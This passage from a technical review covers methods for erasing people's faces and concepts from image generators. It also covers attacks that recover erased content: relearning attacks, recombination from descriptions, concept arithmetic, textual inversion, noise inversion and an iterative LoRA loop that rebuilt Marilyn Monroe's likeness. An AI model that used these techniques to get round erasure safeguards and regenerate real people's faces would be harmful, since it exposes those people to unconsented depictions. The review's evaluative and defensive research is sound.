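With 50 people erased, other people's similarity was 0.36, compared with 0.01 for GUIDE. The drawback was that the targets' similarity was also higher, at 0.24 compared with −0.04. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the targets' score doesn't need to be as low as possible, because nobody knows the score at which people start to see a stranger.

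*SUGAR* reports a study in which participants tried to match an original face to one of five generated faces or chose "none of the above". For each erased person, 80–100% of participants failed to find the match, whether the method was SUGAR or GUIDE. For people who were supposed to remain, participants found the right face 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. The study is good evidence that GUIDE damaged the other faces, but weaker evidence about any one erased person, because each question received only six or seven answers, according to the paper's 2026 supplement.

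### One request after another

Requests for erasure would normally arrive over months, and each new round of training can undo earlier erasures. *ROVER* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this and to stop relearning attacks, in which someone trains the altered generator on pictures resembling the target until the face returns. It pairs each target with a picture of someone else, whose face becomes the anchor.

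To protect earlier erasures, Huang and colleagues add a penalty on each new change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights after the previous request:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}} = \Big\|\Delta\theta - \frac{\theta^\top \Delta\theta}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta\Big\|^2$$

They say that this keeps successive updates at right angles to each other so that they don't interfere, but the formula penalizes the part of each change that is at right angles to the old weights, $\theta$. If $\theta$ is (1, 0) and the change is (2, 3), the penalty is 3² = 9, so training pushes the change towards (2, 0), which is parallel to $\theta$. In a network with millions of weights, nearly all of any change is at right angles to the old weights, so the penalty probably helps mainly by keeping each change small.

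ROVER slowed the loss of earlier erasures but did not stop it. On CelebA-HQ, the targets' average similarity was 0.05 over the first two requests and 0.15 after the fifth. GUIDE's figures were 0.14 and 0.23.

ROVER guards against relearning by comparing the latent codes of the two pictures in each training request. A genuine request pairs the target with someone who looks different, while an attacker pairs the target with near-copies. If the cosine between the codes is 0.5 or more, ROVER freezes the altered generator and trains a decoy copy instead. After such an attack, the similarity was 0.89 with GUIDE and still 0.05 with ROVER.

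The 0.05 follows almost automatically from the design, because the attack never touched the generator that Huang and colleagues measured. The decoy learns the target's face so that the attacker will see it and believe the attack worked. If the attacker can save pictures from the decoy, the attack has worked as far as the target is concerned. The defence also requires all training to go through the owner's system, so it can't protect a model whose weights people can download.

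### Redirecting a face embedding

The same idea carries over to diffusion models. Cancino Estrada and colleagues applied it to Arc2Face, the generator that takes an ArcFace embedding in place of a name. Arc2Face feeds the embedding to its cross-attention layers, so in this model those layers do carry the person's face. Their method, PIU, adapts ESD's goal by putting an anchor person where ESD has the empty prompt:

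$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(c_a) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(c_f) - \epsilon(c_a)\big]$$

Here $c_f$ and $c_a$ are the text encoder's output embeddings for the target and the anchor, and both estimates come from the original model. If that model estimates 0.5 for the target and 0.3 for the anchor, an $\eta$ of 1 gives a goal of 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The goal is beyond the anchor, much as GUIDE's anchor is beyond the average.

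The overshoot was necessary. In a test on ten people, setting $\eta$ to 0, which aims exactly at the anchor, lowered the pictures' similarity to the target only from 0.76 to 0.56. Setting $\eta$ to 1.5 lowered the similarity to about 0.28. A second loss term keeps the model's estimates for other people as they were.

Cancino Estrada and colleagues also looked for the layers that matter most. For each cross-attention layer, they compared how similar the keys and values were for two photographs of the same person and for photographs of different people. The gap was widest around the middle of the network. They retrained only those layers, which hold 4.29% of the weights. Retraining the whole network instead cut the similarity between generated images of other people and photographs of them from about 0.73 to 0.29.

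The main experiment erased 50 celebrities from CelebA-HQ one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model, using about ten photographs per person. It averaged each person's ArcFace embeddings to get a centre and compared new pictures with that centre.

| Model | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity of other people to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| UCE, adapted to Arc2Face | 0.59 | 0.70 |
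| WID, an earlier method for similar generators | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

A different recognition network gave nearly the same figures as ArcFace. UCE's poor result suggests that a single calculation on the key and value matrices, which works well for names, is not enough for a face embedding.

### Changing only the encoder

Many portrait generators take an ordinary photograph and use an image encoder to turn it into a vector for the denoising network. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, change the encoder and leave the rest alone. To find which numbers in the vector carry identity, they use face-swapping software to put a random stranger's face on the target's photograph. The pose and background stay the same, so the difference between the two vectors should mostly reflect the change of person. If $z$ is the vector for the target's photograph and $z_f$ the one for the swapped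 picture, the encoder learns to output

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,\big(M \odot (z - z_f)\big)$$

where $M$ keeps the 40% of numbers that changed most and sets the others to zero, and $\alpha$ is 100. A separate term keeps the encoder's output for other people the same.

Because of the plus sign, the method pushes the vector away from the swapped face, past the target and far out on the other side, instead of turning the target into the swapped face. Suppose the target's vector is (3, 5), the swapped picture's is (1, 4.9), and $M$ keeps only the first number. The goal is then (3 + 100 × (3 − 1), 5) = (203, 5). No real photograph is likely to produce such a vector, so nobody has chosen whose face the generator will draw.

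The set of numbers selected for a target depends only partly on the stranger. Across ten different strangers, the sets selected for the same target overlapped by about 70% on average, compared with 40% expected by chance.

Shi and colleagues tested their method, IREU, on FastComposer, a portrait generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared it with BIA, a 2025 method that alters the middle of the denoising network, and with a version of IREU that shifts the whole vector. With five people erased, the similarity between the target's photograph and the generated picture was 0.02 for IREU and 0.15 for BIA. When 54 participants compared pictures from before and after the erasure, they judged that 12.5% of IREU's pairs and 59% of BIA's showed the same person. Shifting the whole vector erased the targets about as well, but other people's similarity to their own photographs fell to 0.01,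 compared with 0.53 for IREU.

The altered encoder also worked in another generator, PhotoMaker, without further training, which is convenient for a company that runs several generators on its own servers. But as with Counterfactual Feature Steering, anyone who controls the software could undo the erasure, here by restoring the original encoder.

### Choosing the replacement

The average face is an appealing anchor because it belongs to nobody in particular. But it erases average-looking people poorly, and if everyone who asks for erasure gets the same face, anyone who sees it can tell that the person asked. Nguyen and colleagues raise this second objection against both the average face and the noise that some other methods produce. Their evidence is that GUIDE's erased faces form a separate cluster in a map of the generator's internal features, whereas SUGAR's mix with ordinary ones. They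 didn't try to identify erased people from the pictures.

Choosing an anchor who is similar to the target means changing the generator less, but the result may still resemble the target. Cancino Estrada and colleagues choose anchors whose cosine similarity to the target is about 0.2. To see how close that is, they found the most similar other photograph for every picture in CelebA-HQ. The scores clustered around 0.8 when both photographs showed the same person and around 0.25 when they showed lookalikes. An anchor at 0.2 is therefore roughly as close as a typical person's nearest lookalike in a set of several thousand people.

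Recognition software can tell such pairs apart, but viewers might not, particularly if the replacement keeps the target's hair. Viewers might also mistake SUGAR's surrogates for the target, because the method deliberately preserves some of the target's appearance.

More distant anchors erased the target better. In a test on 20 people, anchors at 0.1 left a similarity to the target of 0.29, compared with 0.39 for the closer anchors at 0.2. Cancino Estrada and colleagues say that moving the anchor further away lowered their combined score for erasing the target and keeping everyone else, but their table shows that score rising from 47 to 66, so the argument for 0.2 depends on picture quality.

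An opposite point differs from the target as much as possible but, like an anti-face, can reveal the target to anyone who follows the line back through the average. Because GUIDE uses a fixed distance of 30, they would still have to guess how far along that line the target is. This matters little when the person looking at the anchor uploaded the target's photograph, but it matters more if the picture circulates without the photograph, for example in a company's demonstration of its erasure tool. SUGAR's learned direction prevents this simple reversal, though its surrogates may reveal the target by resembling them.

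PIU's anchors are also real people. After the erasure, a request for a degrading picture of the target would produce someone who looks more like the anchor, who never agreed to that. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that other people's faces hardly drifted towards the anchor with the term that protects them (a similarity of 0.02, against 0.40 without it), but that term doesn't protect the anchor. A developer could reduce the problem by using an invented face, since Arc2Face accepts embeddings of people who don't exist, though an invented face may still resemble a real person.

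### Other photographs, and relatives

An erasure that works only for the photograph used in training is nearly useless, because a user can upload a different one. Seo and colleagues assumed that photographs of one person have neighbouring latent codes, so altering the region around one code would extend the erasure to the others. They tested this on photographs not used in training. *LEGATO* (2026), a later method for the same GAN, uses the same kind of test, and Shi and colleagues ran a similar one.

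| Method | People erased | Similarity, photograph used in training | Similarity, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average face as anchor | 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GUIDE | 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| BIA | 5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| IREU | 5 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The first two rows compare generated faces before and after the erasure, while the last two compare generated faces with the user's photograph, so the two pairs are not comparable. In every row, the erasure is weaker for new photographs, but the similarity stays low with GUIDE and IREU.

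In Seo and colleagues' table, most of GUIDE's improvement on new photographs comes from the anchor, though they credit their adjacency term. Moving the anchor from the average face to the opposite side cut the similarity from 0.28 to 0.15, and adding the adjacency term lowered it only to 0.14. The term helped more when the anchor was the average face, lowering the similarity from 0.28 to 0.21.

PIU's 0.31 already comes from photographs that weren't used in training. Its training also blends the target's embeddings in random proportions, so it covers the photographs and the region between them. In the SUGAR supplement, the researchers added glasses or tattoos to the targets' photographs. The similarity was 0.28 with glasses and 0.34 with tattoos, compared with 0.30 for the unedited photographs, so simple disguises didn't bring the target back.

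These figures are all averages, but someone with fifty pictures of a celebrity can try them all and keep the best result. A stricter test would report the highest similarity over many photographs, including ones from decades earlier or from unusual angles, which are likely to differ most from those used in training.

Extending the erased region to cover the target's more unusual photographs makes it more likely to include a sibling or a parent. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that two photographs with a similarity above 0.6 almost always show the same person, but that the line between same-person pairs and lookalikes is nearer 0.4. A close relative could plausibly score between those two values, and the extended erasure would then replace the relative's face too.

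The results for other people in these experiments provide little evidence about this, because the researchers mostly chose those people from the rest of a celebrity collection, where few would be related to the target. To find out, a tester could upload photographs of the target's consenting relatives before and after the erasure and check whether the generator still draws the right person.

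## Rebuilding an erased face from the features that remain

After an erasure, a generator can still draw everyone else, so it can draw lips, eyebrows and hairlines like the target's. Recombination means recreating the target's likeness by prompting for these features together, without using the name.

Recombination differs from rewording the name, as in "CEO of Tesla" for Elon Musk, because a description of someone's appearance supplies part of the likeness. If recombination produces the person's face, the likeness could have come from the generator's residual knowledge, the user's description or both, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which.

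### The argument

The case for expecting recombination to work has three steps:

1. A face is a combination of features, and many other people share each of them.
2. An erasure has to leave those features in the generator, because pictures of other people need them.
3. Anyone who can specify the combination can therefore get the face back.

People clearly share facial features. When Abudarham and Yovel altered photographs of a man to look like a stranger, every feature they pasted in came from another real man. But a user rebuilding an erased face would have to get the proportions and spacing right as well as the features, because the composite face effect can make the correct eyes look wrong above somebody else's mouth.

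An experiment on objects shows why an erasure has to protect what the target shares with everything else. Pham and colleagues used ESD to erase five kinds of object. The erasure succeeded in 89% of pictures, and a classifier still recognised other objects in 47%. When they trained on more varied prompts without protecting the rest of each prompt, the erasure succeeded in 99%, but recognition of other objects fell to 35%. When they protected the rest of the prompt, the erasure succeeded in 95% and recognition of other objects was 73%. Faces have more in common with each other than garbage trucks and churches do, so a careless erasure of a person could easily do more damage.

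It is less certain that the face can be recovered from the features that remain. An engineer could leave every feature alone and block only the target's combination of them, much as GUIDE and PIU retrain a generator to draw somebody else in one small region of face space. Edits to a name don't attempt this, so anyone who can describe the combination may still be able to generate the face.

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, gave a reason to expect that blocking a single concept would leave gaps. They assumed that the effect of an erasure fades with distance from the target. Let $g^*(c)$ be the pull of a prompt $c$ in the original model, meaning the scaled difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. If $y_0$ is the replacement that the engineer trained in and $c_t$ is the target, the pull in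 the altered model is

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + \big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = e^{-|c-c_t|/\sigma^2}$$

At the target, $\lambda$ is 1 and the replacement is complete. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a prompt at distance 2 has a $\lambda$ of 0.14 and keeps 86% of its original pull. The pulls of several prompts also roughly add up, so "car" and "fast" together give something like a sports car. Several prompts that the erasure barely changed might therefore add up to the pull it removed.

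Petsiuk and Saenko tested this on models from which ESD, UCE and other methods had erased everyday objects, the characters Snoopy and R2-D2, or nudity. Combining inputs brought the erased concepts back much more often than ordinary prompts did, and sometimes produced several pictures of a concept that those prompts had never produced. In some cases the altered models drew nudity more often than the original model.

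The experiments included no real faces, and most of the combined inputs still contained the target's name. The results are therefore better evidence that name-based erasure weakens when a prompt departs from the exact name than that unnamed features can rebuild a person. The mathematical argument also assumes that pulls add exactly, which is true only for some concepts and may not be true for the parts of a face, since viewers don't judge those parts separately. Petsiuk and Saenko suggest that a defence would have to change the model's responses to all concepts, not just those near the target. When the target is a person, that would conflict with the need to preserve other people's features.

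### Singling someone out and drawing them

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a user can specify a face in words. A simple calculation shows how much a description can narrow the candidates. If a quarter of people share a trait, learning that someone has it leaves a quarter of the candidates, which is two bits of information. Ten independent traits like this carry 20 bits and cut the candidates by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, so about 7,600 of 8 billion people would fit the description. With 17 such traits, the expected number of people who fit would be below one.

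Real traits are not independent. If half of all blond people had blue eyes, learning someone's eye colour after their hair colour would add one bit instead of two. But viewers choose among the faces they know, not among 8 billion people. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs only about 12 bits to pick out one, so seven of these traits would usually be enough.

Computers can also identify people from sets of traits. *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (2022) lists a 2014 system that searched among 1,194 people using 46 facial attributes and ranked the right person first 92% of the time.

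Drawing someone takes more information than singling them out. A search system already has pictures of all 1,194 people, so the description only has to distinguish one of them from the rest. A generator has to fill in everything the description leaves out. The 7,600 people who fit ten traits would not all look alike, and a generator can also draw people who fit the description and don't exist.

Michael Lewis estimates that it takes 15 to 22 dimensions to tell familiar faces apart. Even if each of the ten traits fixed one dimension completely, 5 to 12 dimensions would remain open. But a trait doesn't fix a dimension completely. If "thick lips" covers a quarter of all lips, it covers many that the target's friends would not mistake for the target's.

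### Celebrities without their names

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, includes a test that uses descriptions instead of names. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each of 50 celebrities. The researchers generated 30 pictures from each prompt and used GIPHY's detector to check each picture for the celebrity. Their score counts the pictures in which the detector did not find the celebrity, and the table converts this to the share in which it did.

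| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| UCE | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MACE | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| CA, which trains the model to treat the target like an anchor | 29.0% | 9.3% | 10.8% |

The low rates after erasure prove little, because the unaltered model rarely drew the right celebrity from a description, as Wei and colleagues also point out. A developer who reported only that descriptions no longer produced the target would be taking credit for a weakness the model already had.

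Erased objects came back much more readily than erased faces. After MACE had erased an everyday object, the classifier found it in 1.4% of pictures when the prompt named it, but in 29.5% when the prompt was a long description. It makes sense that faces are harder to bring back, since a picture of Serena Williams has to show her particular face, whereas any dog will do for a picture of a dog.

CA seems to have made the erased celebrities easier to generate from descriptions than before the erasure. Residual knowledge could explain this, but the model with CA was also better at drawing celebrities who had not been erased (89.6% recognised, compared with 78.7% for the unaltered model). CA's pictures also used more denoising steps, and this difference in settings may explain both results.

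People did far better than the model. In a check reported in the *EMMA* supplement, four native English speakers read descriptions of ten of the celebrities and tried to pick each one from five options. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This does not mean that the descriptions specified faces, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for "distinctive traits, career highlights, or cultural impact", and a reader could often have identified the person from their career without picturing them. The celebrity part of EMMA therefore mixes a test of recombining features with a test of rewording the name. The tasks also differed, since the people in the check had to choose a name while the model had to produce a face.

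In experiments on Counterfactual Feature Steering, Shivam and colleagues found that "CEO of Tesla" gave 63% of the signal of Musk's name along the direction that represents him in the text encoder. "Founded SpaceX" gave 55%, while Bill Gates gave little. They did not measure the effect on the faces that the model drew. The overlap may help explain why ESD, UCE and MACE also lowered the rates for descriptions in EMMA, since an edit to a name could partly affect phrases that the model associates with it. A description of someone's nose and eyebrows is less likely to be linked to the name in this way.

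Newer generators follow descriptions better, but it is still hard to reproduce a celebrity's likeness from a description alone. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested 14 generators, including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1. A language model described the appearance of 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos without naming them. The generators produced recognisable protected content from these descriptions in 27–28% of cases, averaged over all categories.

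Across all the prompts, with and without names, celebrities had by far the lowest rate of any category. Refusals don't explain this, because the generators refused requests for celebrities less often than requests for most other categories. In a set of examples that included prompts with names, the detector found recognisable content in 40 of 56 attempts to draw Wonder Woman, whose costume is easier to describe than a face, and in 19 of 56 attempts to draw the actor Daniel Craig.

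The true rate for the intended celebrity could be even lower. The detector that Hoag and colleagues used classified 67.7% of images correctly in a separate test and tended to report protected content where there was none. It also looked for any famous person, character or logo, so an image of the wrong actor could count as a success.

### Marilyn Monroe in four rounds

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reports much higher success rates for one person. Fraser tried to generate pictures of Marilyn Monroe with Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using her name or any photographs of her. The prompts described her hair, make-up and features and the style of 1950s Hollywood. Fraser generated a batch of pictures, trained a LoRA (a small add-on to the model) on those closest to Monroe, and repeated the process with the improved model.

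In the first round, 9 of 111 pictures (8.1%) roughly resembled Monroe. The rate rose to about 60% in the second round and 70% in the third, then fell to 53% in the fourth, when pictures tended to either clearly resemble her or not resemble her at all. By then, even a plain request for a studio portrait of a woman often produced someone who looked like Monroe.

The experiment used an unaltered model that could still draw Monroe by name. It is evidence that descriptions can make a model produce a famous face it has learned, but it doesn't test whether they would do so after an erasure.

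Only the first round shows what the description could do alone. Fraser then kept 9 of the 111 pictures, cutting the candidates by a factor of about 12, which added roughly 3.6 bits of information about Monroe's appearance that the prompts didn't contain. The later rounds built on that choice and on further ones. Fraser also changed the second round's prompts to emphasise hair colour more, so it isn't clear how much of the jump from 8% to 60% came from the add-on.

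Suchow and colleagues' search for Barack Obama's face worked in a similar way. In both cases, someone who remembered the face guided the generator by correcting it. Someone who remembers Monroe well might be able to guide a model toward her face even if it was never trained on images of her.

The similarity scores don't show whether the faces were Monroe's, because Fraser compared the pictures only with each other and never with a photograph of her. In one test, 15 pictures had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.447, which indicates that the faces resembled each other. That average is somewhat inflated, because the pictures came from only three random starting points at five guidance strengths, and some were nearly identical.

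Fraser's results show why consistency is not enough. During the early rounds, the generator kept producing another woman's face, which fitted part of the description but looked quite different from Monroe's. A set of pictures of that woman would also have scored as consistent. No outside raters judged whether the final pictures looked like Monroe, so the hit rates depend on the judgement of the person trying to produce her likeness.

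Monroe is also an unusually easy target. Many viewers would recognise her from her hair, make-up and clothes, just as people recognised Al Gore in the altered photograph. Fraser observes that the descriptions produced a stylised icon, while another generator, Grok, produced something closer to archival photographs when given her name. A picture of almost any woman styled as Monroe might count as a success, so the model may have needed little information about her face. Fraser writes that the approach works less well for people with fewer photographs, but tested only Monroe.

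### The missing control

These experiments cannot show whether a likeness came from what the model still stored about the person or from a skilful description, because none repeated the procedure on a reference model that had never seen the target. The reference standard requires this comparison, since it says an altered model must not make the target easier to depict than the reference model does. For Monroe, the ideal control would be to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any pictures captioned as her, then use the same prompts, generate the same number of pictures and have the same person choose among them.

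The results could fall into several patterns:

| Original model | Erased model | Reference model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often draws the target | Often draws the target | Often draws the target | The user supplies the likeness, through the description or by choosing pictures |
| Often | Often | Rarely | The erased model still has information about the target |
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | The description relied on stored identity, which the erasure removed or blocked |
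| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The description is too weak to test the erasure |

The celebrity results in EMMA probably belong in the last row. Fraser's experiment fills in only the first column.

Some controls take less compute than retraining a large generator for each target. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a generator has learned a person's face or is inventing one to suit the name. It pairs the names of 1,269 public figures with similar-looking invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A generator that has learned Foster's face should draw the same woman each time for her real name and a variety of women for the invented one.

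They measured this variety as the spread of the face embeddings:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i - \bar e\|^2$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the embeddings of $k$ pictures, each scaled to length 1, and $\bar e$ is their average. If all the pictures have the same embedding, the spread is 0. Two pictures of unrelated faces, with embeddings such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a spread of 0.5.

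In SDXL, the spread explained 55% of the variation in how closely generated faces matched a real photograph of the person. In one version of Flux, it explained only 14%, perhaps because that model draws similar faces whatever name the prompt contains. Fraser's average similarity among outputs measures much the same thing as the spread, so its value as evidence also depends on how varied the model's faces normally are.

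The same idea could work for descriptions. A tester could describe an invented person using as many traits as in Monroe's description, and similarly unusual ones, then choose a portrait to aim for. If four rounds of choosing pictures led to the invented person as easily as to Monroe, the success with Monroe would not be evidence that the model stores her identity.

A model that can't draw the person by name is another rough substitute for a reference model. Alper and colleagues found that SDXL models drew the actress Casey Wilson with a similarity above 0.37 to her photograph, while Flux models drew a generic face with a similarity below 0.07. If a description produced Wilson equally often in both, the wording would probably be the reason. A difference between the two models would be harder to interpret, because Flux also differs from SDXL in its text encoder and training.

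Details that the description leaves out provide another clue. If a prompt doesn't mention the target's nose, but the nose comes out right repeatedly and more often than in the reference model's pictures, the model probably used information about the target. This test works only with pictures that nobody has selected, since a person choosing the best likenesses would favour the right nose without having to describe it. Whoever judges the likenesses also shouldn't know which model made each picture.

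Such a comparison needs many pictures because descriptions succeed so rarely. If the true success rates were 8% for the erased model and 4% for the reference model, a tester would need about 550 pictures from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about five times as many as Fraser generated in the first round.

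## Recovering an erased face without using words

When a prompt no longer produces the target, the model may have lost the face or only the link between the prompt and the face. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart without words by giving the altered model a half-finished picture, searching for a starting noise that produces the target, or training the model a little further and checking whether the face returns. Like a description, each of these tests also supplies some information about the face, so a likeness doesn't prove that the model still knew it.

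### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

An altered model may draw something else when prompted with "dog". In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a coherent substitute doesn't reveal why the dog is missing, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. They describe two possible reasons. In guidance-based avoidance, the erasure changes where the prompt steers the picture, and the model can still draw a dog if something else steers it there. In destruction-based removal, the erasure makes pictures of dogs unlikely no matter what steers the model.

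To tell these apart, they tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some tests still use the prompt. In textual inversion, a program searches for a new word vector that makes the altered model draw the concept, and in another test a program searches for a misleading prompt. Other tests change the denoising process. One adds extra random noise after each step, so that the picture can stray further from its usual path, and keeps the best of several attempts. In another, the original model carries out the first 10 of 50 steps and the altered model does the rest.

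The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under four of the methods. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| New word vector | 71.2% | 65.9% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
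| Misleading prompt | 26.8% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Finishing the original model's picture | 62.1% | 54.8% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 75.0% | 71.3% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x fit the description of avoidance. Gradient ascent comes closest to destruction, but it also considerably degrades unrelated concepts. STEREO is harder to place. No search found a new input that brought the erased concept back, but when STEREO was given the original model's unfinished pictures, it completed about a fifth of them as that concept. The researchers accept that the division between avoidance and destruction isn't absolute, and recommend several kinds of test.

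The finishing test gives the altered model a lot of help. After 10 steps, the original model may have sketched the outline of a church, which a network that draws buildings well might complete without any particular knowledge of churches. The test could be stricter for a person. Early outlines of different people can look much alike, as with MACE's two Pauls, so the altered model would have to supply most of the details that make the face recognizable as the target's. This experiment did not test that, because none of its 13 concepts was a person.

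A related test hides part of a picture and has the altered model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the completed pictures, but its input included the part that the tester had supplied, so these figures are weak evidence about the model.

Results also vary by erasure method in video. In *PROBE* (2026), a classifier recognised the objects in 56.2% of an unaltered video generator's output. After erasure by three different methods, the probe brought recognition back to 35.0%, 19.5% and 10.3%.

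### Working backwards from a picture

Some ways of running the denoising steps add no new randomness, so a given starting noise always leads to the same picture. In inversion, the tester chooses a picture and a program looks for a starting noise from which the model will reproduce it. If the tester leaves the prompt empty, a block on the target's name has no effect.

With older generators, inverting photographs was a good way to find out what a model could draw. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) describes doing this with a GAN trained on bedrooms. Outdoor scenes came out badly, and a dining table with a white cloth came out looking like a bed.

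A diffusion model's starting noise can carry far more of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise and the finished latent both consist of 16,384 numbers, so the noise has room for the entire picture. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the denoising network has learned nothing and always outputs zero. Each backward step then multiplies the latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$, and each forward step divides by the same factor. If the factors multiply to 0.1, a 3 in the latent becomes 0.3 in the starting noise and returns to 3 at the end. The picture comes back perfectly because the starting noise was a scaled-down copy of it.

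### Swift, Musk and Lambert

In *TINA+* (August 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested inversion on Taylor Swift, Adam Lambert and Elon Musk, after erasing each from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with STEREO. For each person, they used 50 pictures from the unaltered model, all of which the GIPHY detector had recognised. They inverted each picture using the altered model and an empty prompt, generated a new picture from the resulting noise, and counted a success if the detector's first choice was the right name. They also ran five attacks that work through the prompt.

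| Erasure and test | Taylor Swift | Elon Musk | Adam Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, most successful text-based attack | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| ESD, inversion | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| STEREO, every text-based attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEREO, inversion | 94% | 46% | 64% |

After ESD, inversion added little because the best text-based attacks already worked. After STEREO, someone who tested only prompts would have concluded that all three people were gone, but inversion still produced recognisable pictures of them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure methods often cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place.

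These results call for caution even before considering the controls. Musk's 46% is 23 successes in 50 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 60%. The unaltered generator made the test pictures, so an edited copy of it may reproduce them more easily than it would photographs.

The researchers found further evidence inside the network. The starting noises for four erased objects looked alike, but the activity they caused formed a separate cluster for each object. However, they used a different altered copy of the model for each object, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the copies.

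### The same test on an untrained network

Xiang and colleagues then ran inversion on an untrained denoising network with random weights, so inversion should have failed every time.

| Version of inversion | Taylor Swift "recovered" | Van Gogh's style "recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 86% | 48% |
| TINA, the researchers' earlier method | 88% | 60% |
| TINA, starting from a partly noised picture | 60% | 28% |
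| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary inversion thus "recovered" Taylor Swift in 86% of cases from a network that contained no information about her, so the same result on an erased model would not be evidence of residual knowledge. This also applies to the researchers' own earlier method, presented at a conference in 2026, which did slightly worse on this control.

Their correction relies on the size of the numbers in the latent. As noise replaces the picture, the sum of the squared numbers should approach the count of numbers, $D$. At step $t$, its expected value is

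$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $z_0$ is the latent of the test picture. Suppose $\|z_0\|^2$ is 12,000. Halfway through, with $\bar\alpha_t$ at 0.5 and $D$ at 16,384, the expected sum is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192, and the standard deviation works out at about 142. A sum of 10,000 would be almost 30 standard deviations too low, which suggests a faded copy of the picture. TINA+ penalises the search when the sum falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. On Stable Diffusion the sums stayed in the normal range, but on the untrained network they collapsed.

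The 0% is an important improvement and makes the results after STEREO much more credible. However, Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to block a shortcut in the untrained network and then tested it on that same network, so they showed only that it blocks that shortcut. The control covered Swift and Van Gogh but not Musk or Lambert, and no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

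An untrained network is also a weak control. It can't draw eyes, skin or hair, whereas a model with Taylor Swift erased can still draw other faces. The control makes it unlikely that the picture just survived the noise, but it doesn't rule out that any network good at drawing faces could redraw a face the tester gives it.

### Earlier claims based on inversion

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, had already used inversion to argue that erased models retain what they were supposed to forget. They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, but no named people. For each test picture, they looked for a starting noise that reproduced it well and was the sort the model might start from by chance. They found such noises throughout, and often several very different ones for the same picture. They suggested that fully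 erasing a concept may be intractable.

The untrained network undermines the first half of that evidence, since good reproduction doesn't require any knowledge of the subject. The second half, likelihood, offers more protection, but less than it seems to. For random noise of this kind, the negative log-likelihood of a starting noise $z$ is

$$\frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first term is always about 15,056, and typical noise adds about 8,192. The measure therefore depends only on the length of $z$, not on any pattern inside it. As Rusanovsky and colleagues note, a starting noise of all zeros gets the best possible score but produces a poor picture.

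They therefore used a ratio, dividing the distance between the scores for erased pictures and those for real random noise by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio, and the highest they found was 2.49. But a network that turned every picture into a faded copy would shorten the noise for erased and ordinary pictures alike, so its ratio would presumably be close to 1, the same as for a model that had forgotten nothing.

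In one of their own examples, the researchers cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model that was supposed to have forgotten churches. The model roughly reproduced the jumble, although the quality was poor and the starting noise was less likely. The researchers took this as a sign that diffusion models generalise well, and acknowledged that inversion might seem too powerful for the task. They may still be right that visual knowledge survives erasure, and the TINA+ results support that conclusion, but successful inversion in the 2024 experiments is weak evidence for it.

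### A generator that had seen only dogs

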